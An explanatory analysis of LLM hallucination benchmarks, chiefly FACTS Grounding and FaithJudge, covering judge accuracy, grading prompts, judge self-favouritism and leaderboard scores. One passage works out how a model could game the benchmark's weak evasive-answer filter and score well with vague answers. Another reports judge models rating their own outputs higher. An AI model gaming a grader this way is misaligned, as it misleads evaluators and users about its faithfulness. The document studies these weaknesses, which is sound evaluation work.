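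FaithJudge's 84% accuracy was measured on summaries by models from 2024 and earlier, and Tamber and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts on summaries by newer models. If Gemini 2.5 makes different mistakes from the ones annotators marked, the annotated examples will help the judge less, and Gemini's hallucination rate could be low partly because FaithJudge missed some hallucinations.

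Ding and colleagues' test is still the most direct evidence on newer models. It includes summaries by GPT-5, and GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% as a grader. GPT-4o and o3-mini had similar scores on ordinary summaries in the older collections, although a score for single sentences isn't strictly comparable with one for whole summaries. Similar hand-labelled tests for the leading models of 2026 don't appear to exist yet.

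## FACTS Grounding: three judge models and a filter for evasive answers

Unlike FaithJudge, FACTS Grounding, which Google released in December 2024, can grade a response without human annotations of other responses to the same document. It uses judge models from three companies, so that the ranking does not depend on a single developer's model, and a filter meant to stop models from scoring well with vague answers.

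### What the benchmark asks

Each of the 1,719 examples has a document from the web, a request about it written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. One person asked how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now.

The documents in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) average 2,500 tokens but can be as long as 32,000, or about 20,000 words by the paper's estimate. Medicine (29%) and law (22%) are the most common subjects. About three-fifths of the requests require the model to find facts or to find and summarise them. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed creativity, mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning. These exclusions make a failure easier to interpret, because it is unlikely to come from bad arithmetic, but they also remove much of what a lawyer would ask about a contract.

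The document is supposed to contain what each request needs. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure confabulation, and a refusal is always a non-response.

Google published 860 of the examples and kept 859 private. The documents were already online, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, and that the benchmark tests whether a model sticks to the document, not whether it knows the subject. That seems right for the private half. A developer could train on the public half, which should make a model score higher there than on the private half. But Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 6 points higher on the public half in Google's launch results, before its developer could have trained on those examples, so a single gap like this doesn't prove that a model was trained on them.

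### One response through both stages

Suppose the document is the passage about the Halden Bridge and the request is "Tell me about the bridge's history and who can use it today." A model replies:

> The Halden Bridge opened in 1931. In 1974 the county closed it to lorries after inspectors found cracks in two girders. Cars and cyclists still use it, and the county inspects it every year.

The first stage checks whether the response addresses the request. Each judge model receives the request, the response and a second response for comparison. The judge lists what the user asked for and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. Google disqualifies a response only if all three judges report major issues. The response in this example covers the history and the current users, so it passes.

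In the second stage, each judge compares the response with the document. The passage doesn't support the response's claim about yearly inspections, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail a response. Suppose GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flag the claim and Gemini 1.5 Pro doesn't. A model's score is the average of the three judges' pass rates, so this response earns a third of a point.

Another model replies, "The bridge has a long history, and some people still use it." The document supports everything in that reply, so it should receive a full point in the second stage. It scores zero only if all three judges report major issues in the first stage.

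### The same judge with seven prompts

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven grading prompts on responses that people had labelled. They report 402 responses, but their published rates fit 406, of which 344 were faithful and 62 hallucinated. They treat "accurate" as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of hallucinated responses that a judge marked as accurate.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is that share, and the second is the share of faithful responses that the judge failed. Bold marks the prompt chosen for each judge.

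| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from SimpleQA, a test of short answers | 89% / 1% | 94% / 1% | 98% / 1% |
| One verdict on the whole response | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| Label each sentence, then give a verdict | **45% / 11%** | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| Ask about each part of the response separately | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
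| Label each sentence and quote evidence | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| The same, with a warning to be strict | 34% / 35% | **56% / 5%** | **32% / 17%** |
| The strict version, then recheck each sentence | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

The prompt can matter more than the choice of judge, especially for GPT-4o. The strict prompt differs from the one above it mainly by telling the judge to count a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable, and to avoid "world knowledge unless it is truly trivial". With the strict prompt, GPT-4o passed 32% of the hallucinated responses instead of 53%.

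Even with the chosen prompts, the judges missed from a third to more than half of the hallucinated responses. Balanced accuracy was 72% for Claude, 69% for Gemini and 75% for GPT-4o.

Choosing by balanced accuracy instead of macro-F1 would have led to a different prompt for Claude. The prompt that asks about each part separately has a balanced accuracy of 78% and cuts the share of hallucinated responses Claude passes from 45% to 21%. It scored lower on macro-F1 because it also failed twice as many faithful responses, which were far more common in the test set. The published rates are somewhat uncertain. With only 62 hallucinated responses, Claude's 45% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and picking the best of seven prompts on the same data tends to overstate how well that prompt performs.

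On average, the three judges passed 45% of the hallucinated responses and failed 11% of the faithful ones. If those rates held on the benchmark itself, a model that never hallucinated would score about 89%, and one that hallucinated in every response would score about 45%. A true difference of 10 percentage points between two models' hallucination rates would appear as a difference of only 4.4 points in their scores.

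### Most evasive answers get past the filter

Google tested the filter on another 450 labelled responses. The false negative rates were 63% for Claude, 74% for Gemini and 81% for GPT-4o. The paper doesn't say which class is positive, so these rates could mean either that the judges missed most of the evasive responses or that they rejected most of the good ones.

If "positive" meant eligible, the three judges together would have passed at most 83% of the good responses, even if no two judges passed the same one. Google would then have disqualified at least 17% of the good responses, because all three judges would have rejected them. But the filter lowered the models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. (Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1% to 5%.) "Positive" therefore almost certainly means ineligible, and the judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the evasive responses.

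Requiring all three judges to agree makes the filter even weaker. It can catch at most 19%, the share GPT-4o catches alone, and would catch only 2% if the judges' errors were independent. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on faithfulness. Unanimity does protect good responses, because the filter can't wrongly reject more of them than the 5% GPT-4o rejected alone.

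The judges decide on eligibility without seeing the document. Jacovi and colleagues tried including it, and all three judges then missed even more of the evasive responses.

A model could exploit this. If it gave only evasive answers like those in the test set, the filter would leave in at least 81% of them. If the judges then passed faithful responses at the rate they did in the validation, the model would score about 72%, higher than GPT-4o mini's final score of 71.0%. The filter might catch an answer as empty as the one about the bridge's long history more easily than a typical evasive response in the test set, so a model that gave such empty answers might score lower.

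The filter changed the order of the top two models.

| Model | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| o1-mini | 62.5% | 62.0% |
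| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

The swap means little, because the two Flash models were 0.2 points apart before the filter and 0.7 after it, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The drop in a model's score also does not show how often it evaded requests. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 2.9-point drop could reflect only a small part of its evasive responses, or it could come mostly from good responses that the judges rejected by mistake.

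### Judges that grade their own answers

The benchmark also evaluates the three judge models. Jacovi and colleagues found that models scored their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. This alone doesn't prove bias, because the judges' own outputs may be better.

A fairer check is to use a judge from a third company to score the same responses. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o under each judge, in percentage points, before the filter.

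| Judge | Public half | Private half |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +8.5 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | +1.0 | −2.1 |

Gemini, which was not part of this comparison, scored Claude and GPT-4o almost equally. Claude scored itself clearly higher than GPT-4o on both halves, and GPT-4o rated itself slightly more favourably than Gemini rated it. On the public half, Claude ranked its own responses first among the nine models, while the other two judges ranked them fourth. Claude ranked itself fourth on the private half, so the strength of the bias seems to vary with the questions.

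Differences in strictness are much larger. On the public half, Gemini passed 69% of the responses by OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude passed 65% and GPT-4o only 50%. Favouritism can't explain this gap, since GPT-4o is also made by OpenAI and was the strictest judge. The judges' error rates in validation explain it fairly well. For a model that is faithful in 38% of its responses, they predict scores of 71% from Gemini, 62% from Claude and 51% from GPT-4o. If 38% is anywhere near right for o1-preview, it hallucinated in most of its responses, and its published score of about 62% is far too high.

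### What averaging the judges does

Averaging doesn't make the judges more accurate. If one judge passes 56% of hallucinated responses and another passes 32%, averaging their scores is like using a single judge that passes 44%. The errors cancel only where one judge is too lenient and another too harsh, and the result depends on which models are on the panel. Without GPT-4o on the panel, o1-preview's score before the filter would have been 67% instead of 62%.

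Averaging over three judges doesn't remove favouritism either. If a judge adds $b$ points to the score of its own developer's models, their average rises by $b/3$, or about 1.1 points for a bias of 3.23. All nine models at launch came from the three companies that supplied the judges, so equal biases would have left the ranking unchanged. But a model from DeepSeek or xAI would have had a 1.1-point disadvantage. If one judge favours its own developer's models more than the others do, as Claude seems to on the public half, that developer also gains an advantage over the other two.

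Excluding models from grading their own responses could distort the scores more than it corrects them, because the judges differ so much in strictness. GPT-4o is the harshest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro the most lenient, so the change would tend to raise GPT-4o's score and lower Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

| Model | All three judges | Without its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 79.1% |
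| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.8% |

The order reverses completely. Google would first have to adjust for each judge's strictness, for example by comparing how far each model scores above or below that judge's average.

A majority vote on each response would reduce false alarms more than missed hallucinations. If the judges' errors were independent, a vote would cut the share of faithful responses that fail from 11% to about 3%, but would still pass 42% of the hallucinated ones. Models trained on similar text probably make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce that gain, and voting didn't help FaithJudge.

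The averaged ranking seems fairly stable. Jacovi and colleagues also combined the six separate rankings, one for each judge on each half, using a method that considers only the order of the models and ignores the gaps between their scores. This gave the same order as the average.

Later evidence from Google suggests that a panel adds little when the judge has a known answer to compare with. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested models on short factual questions without documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge gave the same rankings as a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. This doesn't show that a single judge would be enough for FACTS Grounding, because looking for one unsupported claim in several paragraphs leaves much more room for favouritism than checking a short answer against a reference.

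### Version 2 and its judges

In December 2025 Google released version 2 as part of a larger set of tests. The requests and documents are the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three original judges, and the grading prompt changed slightly.

Cheng and colleagues tested the old and new judges on 320 newly labelled responses. Their published figures imply that 68 of these were hallucinated. In the table, the new judges use the new prompt and the old judges use the old one.

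| Judge | Hallucinated responses passed | Faithful responses failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (new) | 32% | 27% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 51% | 17% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 71% | 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 85% | 1% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 72% | 21% | 53% |

The new judges are clearly better than the old ones on these responses. But the old judges did far worse here than in Google's first validation, where GPT-4o passed 32% of the hallucinated responses and Gemini 56%. The new responses may contain subtler errors, the people labelling them may have been stricter, or the first test may have overstated the accuracy of the winning prompts. Claude may also have used a different prompt this time, because version 1 did not use the same prompt for all its judges. Whatever the cause, a judge's error rate on one set of responses was a poor predictor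 of its error rate on another.

The differences among the best candidates were also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest macro-F1, 65.3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt had 64.9. With 68 hallucinated responses, this gap could easily be due to chance.

Version 2 keeps the filter for evasive answers, but the two new judges now run it. Catching evasive answers was the weakest part of version 1, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how many the filter catches in version 2.

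A smaller panel also dilutes favouritism less. A bias of $b$ points now adds $b/2$ to the score of a Google or OpenAI model and nothing to one from Anthropic or xAI. If the bias were still 3.23 points, the advantage would be 1.6 points. Cheng and colleagues don't measure the bias for the new judges.

### Results for version 2

The table shows ten of the fifteen models in the paper. Most of the grounding scores have a margin of 2 or 3 points. The last column is the average score on all four tests in the set. The other three tests cover factual recall, web search and images.

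| Model | Grounding (version 2) | All four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 50.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 37.6% |

The judge models came second and third. They lead Claude Opus 4.5 by more than 7 points, which is too much to be explained by favouritism of the size measured in version 1. Favouritism of that size could easily decide the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though. Models from a judge's developer can also score badly, as three of OpenAI's models are at the bottom of the table.

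Newer models weren't always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points lower than GPT-5. Google DeepMind's announcement of the new tests, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor in web search and 35% fewer in factual recall. By the same calculation, it made about 20% more errors in grounding.

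The combined score hides such differences because it averages faithfulness with factuality. Someone choosing a model to answer from documents should look only at the grounding column, where o3 scores far below Claude Opus 4.5 despite having a slightly higher combined score.

The scores also don't measure the share of facts a model gets right. In the grounding test, a response with twenty supported claims and one unsupported claim fails, and so does a disqualified response with no errors. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* misreads Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% this way, concluding that the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time.

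The judges' mistakes affect the scores too. At the error rates measured in the validation, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%, and one that hallucinated in every response would score about 42%. But o3 and o4-mini scored well below 42%. Either the filter disqualified many of their responses, or the judges caught a larger share of their hallucinations than in the validation. The validation rates therefore can't be used to correct every model's score, as was also true of FaithJudge.

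### Comparing scores over time

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even though the requests are identical. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects results reported by developers, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025, when only version 1 existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% on version 2. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but most of the 14-point drop probably comes from stricter judges. Google could make the scores comparable by having the new judges regrade the responses from version 1.

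The same problem will return whenever Google replaces the judges. It can't keep them forever, because developers retire old models and weak judges miss the subtler errors of strong models.

Google also has an interest in the results, since its models lead both published tables. Kaggle now holds the private examples and runs the tests, but Google owns Kaggle. GPT-4o, a judge from outside Google, also ranked Google's two Flash models first and second on both halves of version 1, which offers some reassurance about that version's results.

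By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had taken the lead in grounding with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that follows public leaderboards. The same issue reports results for the newer GPT-5.4 on other benchmarks but no grounding score. It also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on all four tests combined, with 67.71%. Google had published a higher score, 68.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro in December, so the live leaderboard may not match the paper exactly.

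GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2 points, about the margin of error on either score. If the validation error rates apply to GPT-5.2, its score is also within 2 points of what these judges would give a model that never hallucinated, so a more faithful model could score only slightly higher.
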